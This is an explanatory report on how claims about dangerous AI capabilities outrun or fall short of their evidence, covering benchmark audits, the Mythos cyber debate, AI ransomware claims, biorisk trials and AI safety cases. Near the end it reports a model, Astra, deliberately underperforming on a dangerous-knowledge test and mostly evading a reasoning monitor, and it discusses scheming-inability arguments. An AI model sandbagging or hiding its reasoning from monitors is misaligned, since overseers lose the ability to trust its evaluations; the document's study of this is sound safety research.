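A rater can apply the four dimensions to a claim as well as to a test result. A headline that says a model attacked a network alone overstates the model's autonomy if a person chose every target in the test. To find out how often claims go beyond their evidence, researchers would need to code a large sample of claims about dangerous AI, comparing what each asserts about output, autonomy, persistence and real-world effect with what its evidence shows. Nobody appears to have published such a count, so any percentage would be a guess. The nearest evidence comes from counts of related problems, mostly in research unrelated to danger.

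### Counts from neighbouring subjects

The largest count of overbroad claims is in *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), which used a language model to code 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. It estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) state their conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. The tested models were often old. Among the 12,668 papers that could be ranked, the median paper's model trailed the best one available by about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

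Broad wording of this kind is more misleading when a model fails a task than when it succeeds. An old model's success shows that at least one AI system can do the task, but concluding from its failure that "AI can't do this" also covers newer models that nobody tested. The same habit in writing about dangerous capabilities would produce more false reassurance than false alarm. Gringras and Salahshoor do not say how many of the conclusions are wrong. Finding out would require repeating the tests on better models.

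*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured exaggeration more directly. Eight language models scored 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers, comparing each claim with the rest of its paper, from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). Agreement with two human raters was 0.62, where 1 is perfect, but the raters checked only 30 claims. The scale also does not measure understatement, so the study could not detect false reassurance.

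### How much the tests cover

Other studies examine what the available tests can show. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, so a claim about how well a model would do a job usually rests on a test of something simpler. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 53.4% came with evidence that they measured what they were supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

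In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort 194,955 questions from six widely used general benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that EU guidance tells developers to assess. Only 31 questions concerned offensive cyber skills, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 5 concerned autonomy. None concerned self-replication. The sample left out specialised benchmarks such as the Virology Capabilities Test, so the figures do not cover every test developers run.

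The same study reports 88.2% coverage for harmful manipulation, but Prandi and colleagues counted questions about false statements and social bias as evidence on manipulation. Only 642 questions (0.3%) were about persuading or deceiving anyone. Nearly all the bias questions came from one benchmark, BBQ. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found that models' rankings on BBQ accuracy follow their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests, so much of the reported coverage may measure reasoning.

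Studies of people are scarcer. By mid-2026 at least 11 biology trials had compared people with and without AI, but only two took place in a laboratory, and both recruited novices. In persuasion, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found seven studies that met its criteria, and the outcomes it coded included attitudes, intentions and behaviour. An average pooled across these outcomes can't support a claim about behaviour alone.

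In June 2025 Epoch AI audited the biological risk tests of eight developers. Four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released nothing showing whether they had run any. Public benchmarks, most of which had saturated quickly, were the most common kind of test. Benchmarks of all kinds made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

Developers published too little detail about most of the other tests for outsiders to judge them. In one Anthropic trial, the threshold for serious concern was five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold was 125%, but the report did not say whether scores could exceed 100%. Epoch AI concluded that the developers' tests were not strong evidence that models could help amateurs make biological weapons. The tests did not rule out that possibility, however, and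 Epoch AI thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the STREAM reporting standard. Seven of the standard's 23 criteria were met by none of the reports, including the requirement to state what result would have proved the conclusion wrong. Without that statement, a reader can't check whether a claim that a model is "below our threshold" goes beyond the evidence. OpenAI has since given pass marks for several of the biology tests it ran on Astra, which may mean that practice has improved.

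### Grades for the EU's four systemic risks

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", but does not specify which tests count as evidence. A Code of Practice names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dashboard that grades 18 models and their developers on all four, from F− to A+, using 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks.

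For each item, the system rewrites the request in four ways and also places it in an invented workplace scenario with documents and a conversation history. In the worst-case view, the item gets the lowest of the resulting scores. Anthropic has the best overall grade, a B+, and the table shows what its grades measure in the worst-case view.

| Risk | Anthropic's grade | What counts towards it | What it does not measure |
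|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | A− | Whether models withhold useful help, on two tests | How much the models know |
| Cyber offence | B | Whether models give help with attacks, on three tests | Whether they could complete an attack |
| Loss of control | B+ | Forced-choice questions about power, survival and siding with other AI systems, from one benchmark | What models do when they can act |
| Harmful manipulation | C+ | Eleven measures, including ratings of political leaders and willingness to act as an unethical persuader | Whether anyone's opinion changes |

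One of the three cyber tests, AgentHarm, gives a model criminal tasks but no tools to carry them out. According to the dashboard, this measures whether the model agrees to help, not whether it could complete them. Anthropic scores 93.8 on AgentHarm and averages 63.0 on the other two tests. Without AgentHarm, Anthropic's cyber grade would fall from B to B−.

Including a test of hazardous knowledge would have a larger effect on the CBRN grade, lowering Anthropic's from A− to C+. The dashboard displays this test as a diagnostic but leaves it out of the grade. Correct answers lower the score, and Anthropic gets 8.1 out of 100 because its models know most of the answers. Leaving the test out is defensible, since a model may know something dangerous and reliably refuse to share it. But the A− then means that the models withheld help in these tests, and someone who got past their refusals could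 still get the knowledge from them.

Users can also make general ability count against a model. The dashboard combines its safety score s with a general capability score c, both out of 100:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w,

where the user sets w between 0 and 1. A model with s = 80 and c = 60 scores 80 at w = 0, about 57 at w = 0.5 and 40 at w = 1. But c comes from a general index of intelligence, so even at w = 1 the score does not measure skill at cyberattack or biology.

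Models score 14 to 37 points lower in the worst case than on average. Some of this drop occurs simply because a model has more chances to fail. If a model independently fails each of five versions of a request 10% of the time, its average score is 90, but it passes all five only 59% of the time. Rewording alone moved no model's average by more than 3.5 points from its score on the original items, although the workplace scenarios often had a larger effect. The worst case is a sensible guide to what a persistent user could obtain, but a large drop does not prove that rewording weakened the safeguards.

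Emmerson and colleagues state that the dashboard does not completely measure systemic risk or legal compliance, and they do not intend it to certify anyone as safe. They add that benchmarks cover the four risks unevenly, that experts may disagree about which benchmark belongs to which risk, and that invented scenarios cannot reproduce the full range of real use. Of the 21 people they surveyed who had explored the dashboard, 20 said they understood what a score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent.

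### One result at three stages

A claim can go beyond its evidence in the study itself, in the developer's summary or in the headline. The results of o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test illustrate all three.

| Stage | Wording or result | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Study | o3 got 43.8% of the questions right; expert virologists averaged 22.1% in their own specialities | Nothing yet: this is a result about written answers |
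| Developer's summary | OpenAI's models are "on the cusp" of giving novices real help with making known biological threats | Adds a user and a physical result |
| Headline | "AIs are expert level at many virology skills" | Replaces one model with "AIs" and written answers with "skills" |

OpenAI's summary goes furthest beyond the evidence, because it infers uplift from a model's answers to questions. OpenAI based that claim on several other tests and an easier version of this one, in which the model picks a single correct answer. Reed and colleagues note that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the easier version, which suggests no progress. On the harder version in the table, which SecureBio recommends, o1 scored only 35%.

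"On the cusp" also implies that the models could not yet help novices in this way. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises OpenAI for not explaining how it reached that conclusion, even though o3 matched or beat experts on most of the tests. It examines six such reassurances, about biology and cyberattack, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's reassurance about cyberattack is the only one for which it accepts that the reported scores look low enough. Six conclusions from a single season are too few to establish a general rate.

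The word "skills" in the headline overstates the result by suggesting laboratory work that nobody tested, while "expert level" understates it, since the model outscored nearly all the experts. A single verdict of "accurate" or "misleading" would hide this difference, which is a reason to code each dimension separately.

Researchers can limit overstatement by stating the conditions of a finding in the paper's title. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote in theirs that AI out-persuades expert humans "in text-based dialogue", so anyone who leaves out that condition has to do so deliberately.

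### How to count blurred claims

The unit of analysis should be one claim paired with the evidence it relies on, because a single report may contain both careful and careless claims. For each of the four dimensions, two coders would independently record whether the claim asserts it, denies it or leaves it out, and whether the evidence supports it, counts against it or does not test it. They should code the claims before seeing the evidence, so that knowledge of the study does not affect how they read its claims.

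*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar comparison for research on the inner workings of language models. It places claims and evidence on a ladder with three rungs: two things occur together, changing one changes the other, and a particular outcome would have been different if something else had been. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. For example, a chat log showing that a fraudster used AI is on the bottom rung, so it does not support the claim that AI caused the fraud, which is on the top rung.

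The coders also need rules for vague wording. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents, coders record only what a source says occurred, support every label with an exact quotation, and write "unknown" if no passage supports a label. These rules work better for evidence than for headlines, because readers may infer more than a headline states. For example, many would assume from "AI hacks company" that nobody helped the AI. A separate panel of ordinary readers could report what they took each claim to mean.

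Agreement between coders is harder to measure than it looks. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose each coder finds that 5% of claims assert persistence, and they agree on 94% of all claims. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so κ is only 0.37. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives 0.93.

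κ and AC1 can diverge even more in real data. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether 568 comments by human peer reviewers were correct. They agreed on 84.7%, which gave a κ of 0.12 and an AC1 of 0.81. In the persistence example, at least one coder marked 8 of every 100 claims, and both marked only 2 of those 8, so the high AC1 comes almost entirely from claims that are plainly not about persistence. A report should therefore give both statistics and the raw table.

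A third coder could settle disagreements, as in *FactReview* (2026), where two people agreed on the status of 82.6% of 500 claims about research papers.

The sample should cover biology, cyberattack and persuasion, include both alarming and reassuring claims, and draw on studies, developers' summaries and headlines. Combining these categories gives 18 groups. With 100 claims in each group, the margin of error for a single group would be about 10 percentage points, and each coder would have to read 1,800 claims. The groups matter because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, some risks have robust empirical evidence and others rest on modelling or theory. A single overall rate would depend on how many claims came from each group.

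Researchers should draw the claims from fixed lists, such as every system card published in a year and a random selection from a news archive. A search for controversial claims would mostly find those that critics had already picked out. Reassuring claims need a deliberate search, since many are a single sentence in a system card and never reach a headline. For part of the sample, coders should also trace each result from study to summary to headline. Otherwise, a high rate of overstatement in headlines might only mean that journalists prefer to cover studies that overstate their own results.

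## Examples of inflated and deflated claims

Claude Mythos Preview has attracted both inflated claims, which overstate the danger shown by the evidence, and deflated claims, which understate it. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave selected technology companies access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

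A video by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours described Mythos as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". Wiblin, who wrote the line, has since withdrawn it and explained why he made the claim in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*. Mythos could apparently find serious flaws in every major browser and operating system that Anthropic tried. The best state hackers have a similar ability and can get into almost any ordinary device, so he inferred that Mythos could too, given time, computing power and some help from Anthropic.

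By leaving out the help, the video exaggerated the model's autonomy. The inference also equated finding flaws with breaking in, which may require an attacker to combine several flaws. Only the best state-level groups have shown they can break into iPhones remotely, and Anthropic had not published enough to establish that Mythos could get into fully updated Windows, Mac or Linux machines. Wiblin still thinks he was right that AI's effect on computer security called for a major response.

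### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) distinguishes discovering a weakness in software from exploiting one. Exploitation means working out how to use a known weakness to do something the software should prevent, such as running an attacker's commands.

The evidence of progress is much stronger for exploitation. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Wiblin cites a direct comparison in which Claude Opus 4.6 produced two fully working exploits for a version of Firefox and Mythos produced 181.

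Epoch AI found no public benchmark for vulnerability discovery on which the best models could still improve, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations reported. The count was 2.42 times its 2025 baseline in April and 3.62 times in May. But the count depends on how hard people look as well as how good their tools are. If a new model found 20% more flaws per dollar and companies spent three times as much, the count would also rise 3.6-fold, mostly because of the spending. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so spending may also explain a large part of the actual increase.

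Firefox's record separates the effects of new search software and a new model a little better. According to Wiblin, its security fixes went from about 25 a month in 2025 to about 65 in February and March 2026, when its developers had new search software and Opus 4.6. They reached 423 in April, when the developers had Mythos. This suggests that both the software and the model helped, although the developers may also have searched harder in April.

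In April, the think tank IAPS read Anthropic's own assessments as showing that Mythos's most significant advance was in finding flaws. Epoch AI reached nearly the opposite conclusion two months later. It thinks earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos is mainly better at judging their severity and avoiding false alarms. These improvements could still matter a great deal, since people have to check every report.

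Some sceptics argued that Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5, partly because Anthropic had two versions of Mythos Preview. Some published scores came from an early version that was very close to GPT-5.5, while the companies in Project Glasswing received a much stronger one. The sceptics often read the scores correctly but applied them to the wrong version. Several of the first benchmarks people used for the comparison were also nearly saturated, which hid the difference between the models.

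Sceptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5's release had not led to a catastrophe, but safeguards may have worked, criminals may have been slow to act, or victims may not have noticed any break-ins yet.

James Lewis of the think tank CEPA makes a different sceptical argument, about real-world effect. He thinks the leading cyber powers have had similar abilities for years and that Mythos would mostly lower their costs, while less skilled criminals would gain the most. That could be true even if Mythos is as good at exploitation as Epoch AI found. But Lewis gives no test results comparing Mythos with state hackers, and outsiders can hardly check those states' secret abilities.

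### Two scans of curl

The most quoted evidence against Mythos comes from curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of phones, cars and other devices. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), by curl's lead developer, describes a scan of curl's code in May. Someone else with access to the model ran it on 178,000 lines of code and sent Stenberg a report that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one of the five and rated it low severity.

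Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that curl received a much longer list in November from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that checks important open-source projects.

| The curl team's verdict | Mythos scan, May 2026 | OSS-Scanner, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 1, low severity | 5, all low severity |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Neither | 3 | 4 |
| Total reported as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |

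The fall in the confirmed share from 20% to 11% doesn't show that Anthropic's models got worse, because Stenberg does not know which model OSS-Scanner uses, and by November his team had become stricter about what it accepted as a vulnerability. In both cases, the AI's count of vulnerabilities was several times too high. Following the advice in one of the November reports would have created the flaw the report warned about.

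After the May scan, Stenberg concluded that the hype about Mythos had been "primarily marketing" and said he saw no evidence that it found flaws better than earlier tools. The second point is reasonable for curl. But curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs, and earlier AI tools had already prompted 200 to 300 fixes in less than a year. A model that is much better at finding flaws might still find few in curl but many in other programs. Stenberg also warned that he had looked at only one codebase.

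He also wrote that AI tools in general are far better at finding flaws than older software, and that any project that has not used them will probably find a huge number of flaws once it does. Someone who quotes only the single low-severity finding to argue that AI is no threat to software security therefore gets his view backwards.

Curl may also have had many flaws that weren't on the short list. Stenberg (2026) announced that curl would bring forward its October release to fix a high-severity vulnerability, and would also fix 21 lesser ones. Some of these may have entered the code after May, but if the high-severity one was already there, the Mythos scan missed it.

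### AISLE's test of small models

A second argument against Mythos was that much cheaper models could do the same work. AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws, gave small models the pieces of code relevant to the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. Results differed sharply on a harder, 27-year-old flaw, but one small model worked out the main chain of reasoning behind it.

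Anthropic had described Mythos as finding the FreeBSD flaw by itself. The models AISLE tested were given the function that contained the flaw and told that it handled network data and that a particular length value came from that data. This was a strong hint, because the flaw was a failure to check the length. A large codebase can have hundreds of thousands of files, so finding the right function is a large part of the job. AISLE's test measured whether a model could recognise a flaw after people had selected the function for it.

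Testing a model only on flawed code also doesn't show how often it raises false alarms. A reader raised this problem, and two days after Anthropic's announcement AISLE tested six of the models three times each on both the original function and the repaired one.

| Model | Correct on the flawed code | Correct on the repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
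| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The models caught the flaw in all 18 attempts but reported a flaw in 12 of 18 attempts on the repaired code. If 1 function in 1,000 has a serious flaw, a model that always catches it but raises a false alarm on two-thirds of the others would produce 666 false alarms for every real finding. The repaired function is probably harder to judge than most safe code, so the overall false-alarm rate may be much lower. But even a 1% rate would mean about ten false alarms for each real flaw.

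Fort accepts this and argues that the system around the model has to filter out the mistakes. He proposes running cheap models over everything, so that wide coverage can make up for their lesser ability. AISLE's record supports this better than its test of small models does. Since mid-2025 its system has found more than 180 vulnerabilities that outsiders confirmed, using models from several companies. This is good evidence that discovery did not depend on Mythos, although it doesn't show how much of the work the smallest models could have done.

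The test provides even less evidence about exploitation. A working attack on the FreeBSD flaw was too large for the available space, so Mythos split it across 15 separate requests. None of the small models proposed this when AISLE described the problem to them. Several suggested other methods, but AISLE did not test them. Fort states that the experiments do not show that open models can find and exploit the flaw from start to finish.

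Some accounts of the test ignored that limit. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that sceptics widely cited the test as showing that Mythos's abilities were greatly exaggerated. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* has a headline in which small models "hunt" the same bugs, although people had already done the searching for them. The more modest claim has held up better. Epoch AI later agreed that models before Mythos were good at finding vulnerabilities, and in Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), a security expert said that a company without access to Mythos would find plenty of flaws with an ordinary model.

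### Forty thousand candidate molecules

An older claim from chemistry went straight from a computer's output to a physical weapon. In a 2022 paper on the misuse of drug discovery, Urbina and colleagues made software that normally avoids toxic molecules search for them instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 candidates that it scored as sufficiently toxic, including the nerve agent VX, but the researchers made none of them.

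The summary "AI invented 40,000 chemical weapons in six hours" overstates this result. The toxicity of the new molecules was only a prediction, and a weapon also has to be possible to make, store and deliver, none of which the software worked on. Since nobody tested the new candidates, the study can't show how many would have been as toxic as predicted.

The result was still reasonable cause for concern. The software had generated known chemical weapons, so its predictions had some value, and if even 1% of them were right, 400 of the molecules would be highly toxic. The paper is strong evidence that such software can easily produce dangerous ideas, but very weak evidence about how many people could turn one into a weapon.

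### Two claims about AI ransomware

Ransomware locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. The working paper came from MIT's business school, and two of its four authors worked for the company Safe Security.

The paper counts 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks, or 80.83%, as AI-driven. But 2,272 is exactly the number of attacks attributed to eight criminal groups that the paper labels as AI-enabled. An attack therefore counted as AI-driven because of who carried it out, and no evidence was required that AI played any part in it. The result also depends heavily on a few labels. If the 815 attacks by LockBit, the largest group, are not counted as AI-driven, the share falls to 52%.

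The paper did not establish what AI did in each attack (autonomy) or whether the attack would have happened without it (real-world effect). Yet it described AI as automating entire attack sequences and gave WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, although both date from 2017 and spread by conventional means. In September, Sivesind (2025) repeated the figure in *When Ransomware Meets AI* and wrote that attackers were deploying AI agents that could run ransomware campaigns autonomously.

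Security researchers then criticized the paper. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many ransomware groups, called it "absolutely ridiculous" and objected that it gave no evidence for labelling nearly every major group as using AI. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and promised an update. It also gave its blog post about the paper a more neutral title, as Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports. Siegel replied that the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that someone should find a way to measure it. The true share remains unknown, and the withdrawal does not show that AI use was rare.

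On 27 August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) reported that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, PromptLock, which used a language model to write malicious scripts as it ran. ESET already considered it a proof of concept, a demonstration that something can work. But Witts (2025) wrote the same day, in *First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers*, that ESET had found it "in the wild", which normally means that attackers are using it.

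ESET found the PromptLock samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files to be checked. A week later, ESET updated *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025) to say that academic researchers had contacted it about a prototype closely resembling PromptLock. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* confirms that a team at New York University made it. According to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*, it doesn't work outside a laboratory.

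*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a system in which a language model directs an attack, from examining the victim's files to writing the ransom note. This is evidence of considerable autonomy under controlled conditions. However, the prototype cannot keep its access, spread through a network or use advanced methods to avoid detection. It also had no victims. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) classifies the case as a hazard because harm was plausible but had not occurred.

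Dismissing the whole idea because of this mistake would also have been wrong, because ten months later the inflated description of PromptLock fairly accurately described a different attack. CyberScoop reports that in late June 2026 an attacker used an AI agent to run an extortion operation against a real target, which the security company Sysdig considers the first such case. The agent broke into connected systems, stole login details, encrypted data and delivered the ransom note, though it did not carry out every step.

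### RAND's 2024 red-team study

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews a biology study that had no comparison group and another that was too small to rule out a substantial effect. In the first, from 2023, three groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training. But nobody attempted the task with only the internet, so the study could not measure how much more the chatbots helped.

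RAND's 2024 study tested whether access to a language model helped people plan a biological attack. The 45 participants, who had varying knowledge of biology and of language models, worked in groups. RAND randomly assigned some groups to use the internet and a language model, and others to use the internet alone. Experts then scored the plans, and the groups with a model did not score significantly higher.

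The study was too small to show on its own that the models gave no uplift, though people have taken its result as evidence of this. Peppin and colleagues, for example, rely partly on it to conclude that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk that someone could plan and carry out a biological attack. Even if all 45 people had written separate plans, an effect would have had to be about 0.85 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An effect that large would move an average participant to around the 80th percentile of the internet group. Because people worked in groups, there were fewer plans to compare, so the effect would have had to be even larger.

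Participants also met refusals from the models, so the result describes only the help that a user got with safeguards on.

The other studies in the review don't remove the uncertainty. OpenAI tested 100 people and found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but did not give full details of its statistical significance, yet the review counts this among the non-significant results. Peppin and colleagues do note that RAND presented its findings as exploratory and did not rule out danger from later models.

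That caution was justified, because AISI and Anthropic later found that newer models helped people write better plans for recovering a virus. The review's other main argument, that planning is only one stage of an attack, has held up better. It is a good reason to study the later stages, as the Active Site trial did, but it doesn't make a weak test of planning proof of safety. The Active Site result is easy to misread in the same way.

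### Bowman on underclaiming

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that researchers tired of hype often underclaim, which he defines as implying that the best AI systems are significantly less capable than they are. He writes about language technology in general, but several of the errors he describes also appear in the cases above.

One way to deflate a claim is to cite an old model's failure as a limit on current ones. A well-known 2017 paper showed that small additions to a text could fool systems that answered questions about it. Researchers still cited this years later as a weakness of current AI, although the best score on one version of the test had risen from 39 in 2017 to 69 in 2019, which roughly halved the errors. Bowman looked at ten 2021 conference papers that analysed language models and found that none covered a model released after summer 2019. Anyone who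 judged the April version of Mythos Preview by the early one made the same mistake, though the two versions were much closer in time.

Treating a deliberately difficult test as a measure of general ability can understate what a model can do. Some researchers build tests entirely from questions that a particular model gets wrong. That model scores zero by design, even if it gets 99% of ordinary questions right. Mythos's scan of curl had a similar effect, though not by design, because earlier tools had removed many of the flaws that were easiest to find.

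Bowman gives two main reasons why underclaiming is dangerous. The first is that it can damage researchers' credibility. Researchers who worry about a harmful system may play down its abilities in the hope that companies won't use it. But a company that sees the system working well has little reason to trust them afterwards, even when they correctly warn that it harms people. The second is that governments and researchers can't plan for more capable systems if they misjudge what current ones can do.

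He proposes that anyone describing a model's failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was significantly less capable than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. He limits this to failures because researchers usually check whether a new model can repeat an old one's successes but are much less likely to check whether it repeats the failures. An outdated report of failure can therefore go uncorrected for years.

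This is a good rule for dangerous capability claims, but the report should also state how large an effect the test could have detected and whether safeguards were on, because a refusal can look like inability. RAND's study would have been harder to misread with both facts beside its result. Bowman thinks hype is probably worst in company publicity and the media, and he does not argue that underclaiming is more common than hype.

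### Incentives in both directions

A dramatic claim can bring a developer attention and customers, and critics also suspect a political motive. Lewis, writing for CEPA, attributes some of the alarm about Mythos to a publicity campaign meant to win regulation that favours its maker. Fear of AI attacks helps security companies sell their products and brings journalists readers. Academic researchers may also benefit, because large numbers attract more attention than careful estimates.

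The incentives to play down danger are just as real. A developer that wants to release a model would prefer test results that don't trigger restrictions. Competitors may want to show that a rival's model is nothing special, and AISLE had an obvious interest in the conclusion that the system matters more than the model. Critics known for exposing hype can lose standing by admitting that a claim is true. Volunteers who maintain free software have reason to be impatient, because every false alarm takes up their time.

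The same organisation can face both pressures. Anthropic could gain from making Mythos seem powerful, but it gave up revenue by keeping the model from the public. Some companies published results that did not help their publicity. AISLE disclosed its models' failures on the repaired code, and ESET published the update that weakened the most alarming interpretation of PromptLock.

Anthropic also made some of its claims about Mythos checkable. Wiblin notes that the company published cryptographic hashes of its reports on vulnerabilities it had not yet disclosed. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it reveals almost nothing about the contents. Once the flaws are fixed and Anthropic releases the reports, anyone can recompute the hashes and see whether they match. A match can prove that Anthropic had written the reports by the time it published the hashes, but not that the flaws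 were serious or that an older model would have missed them.

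## What this means for safety cases

A developer that wants to release a model has to argue that it is not too dangerous, and the evidence for that can fall short in the same ways as the evidence that a model is dangerous. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK's nuclear industry began using safety cases formally in 1965. Other industries where a failure can kill people later adopted them.

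Safety cases for AI often use one of two arguments. An inability argument is that the model could not cause the harm in question even with no protections in place. A safeguards argument is that the model could cause the harm, but refusals, monitoring and other protections will prevent it. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a developer can rely on inability until a model has a dangerous capability, and then needs safeguards.

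### The parts of a safety case

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out an inability argument for cyberattack in detail. Its top claim, that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, is too vague to test, so the paper breaks it down into specific threats. Each threat has an attacker, a method and a target, such as a non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The paper then replaces each threat with exercises in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string. Test results can support or refute the resulting claim that the model, or a non-expert using it, scores below a trained beginner.

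The arguments in a safety case connect each claim to the ones below it, and each argument relies on an assumption. Breaking a risk into threats assumes that the list of threats is complete. Using exercises to stand in for a threat assumes that someone who fails the exercises would also fail at the real attack. Construct validity and elicitation both affect whether the second assumption holds. Contamination matters less in a safety case than in a claim that a model is dangerous, because it makes a model look more capable than it is.

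The template also lists defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. One is that the model might deliberately underperform. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought current models were very unlikely to be capable of this. By September 2026 Astra could do it when OpenAI instructed it to, and its accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately answered wrong. A safety case that assumes the model is not underperforming would now need much more evidence for that assumption than it did in 2024.

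Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, object that AI developers write their safety cases too late. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and tests before release are only part of the argument for its safety. A case assembled at the end, from tests that found no problem, can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made. Goemans and colleagues do look beyond release in one respect. Their template relies on the developer to watch for unforeseen kinds of attack and withdraw the model if necessary, but they concede that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

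### Missing ingredients

Some later inability arguments are indirect, meaning that the developer tests a skill the harmful act is supposed to require rather than the act itself. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) describes both direct and indirect tests for manipulation, where a realistic direct test needs human participants. In the indirect tests, the developer checks whether the model lacks strategic planning, insight into people's minds, or situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is in).

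An indirect argument can fail in two ways: the model may have the skill, or the harm may not require it. Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro had both problems, according to an outside review by Barrett and colleagues (2026), *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. DeepMind had argued that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could do severe harm only if it had basic situational awareness and could hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

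The reviewers answered with two accidents in which privileged access and weak controls were enough to cause large losses, without anyone having to hide anything. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike loss, estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone, is above it.

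They also judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini was poor at the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked these skills in actual use. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it purely as research. If it was research, the weaknesses matter less, but a company could not safely reuse the argument for a real decision.

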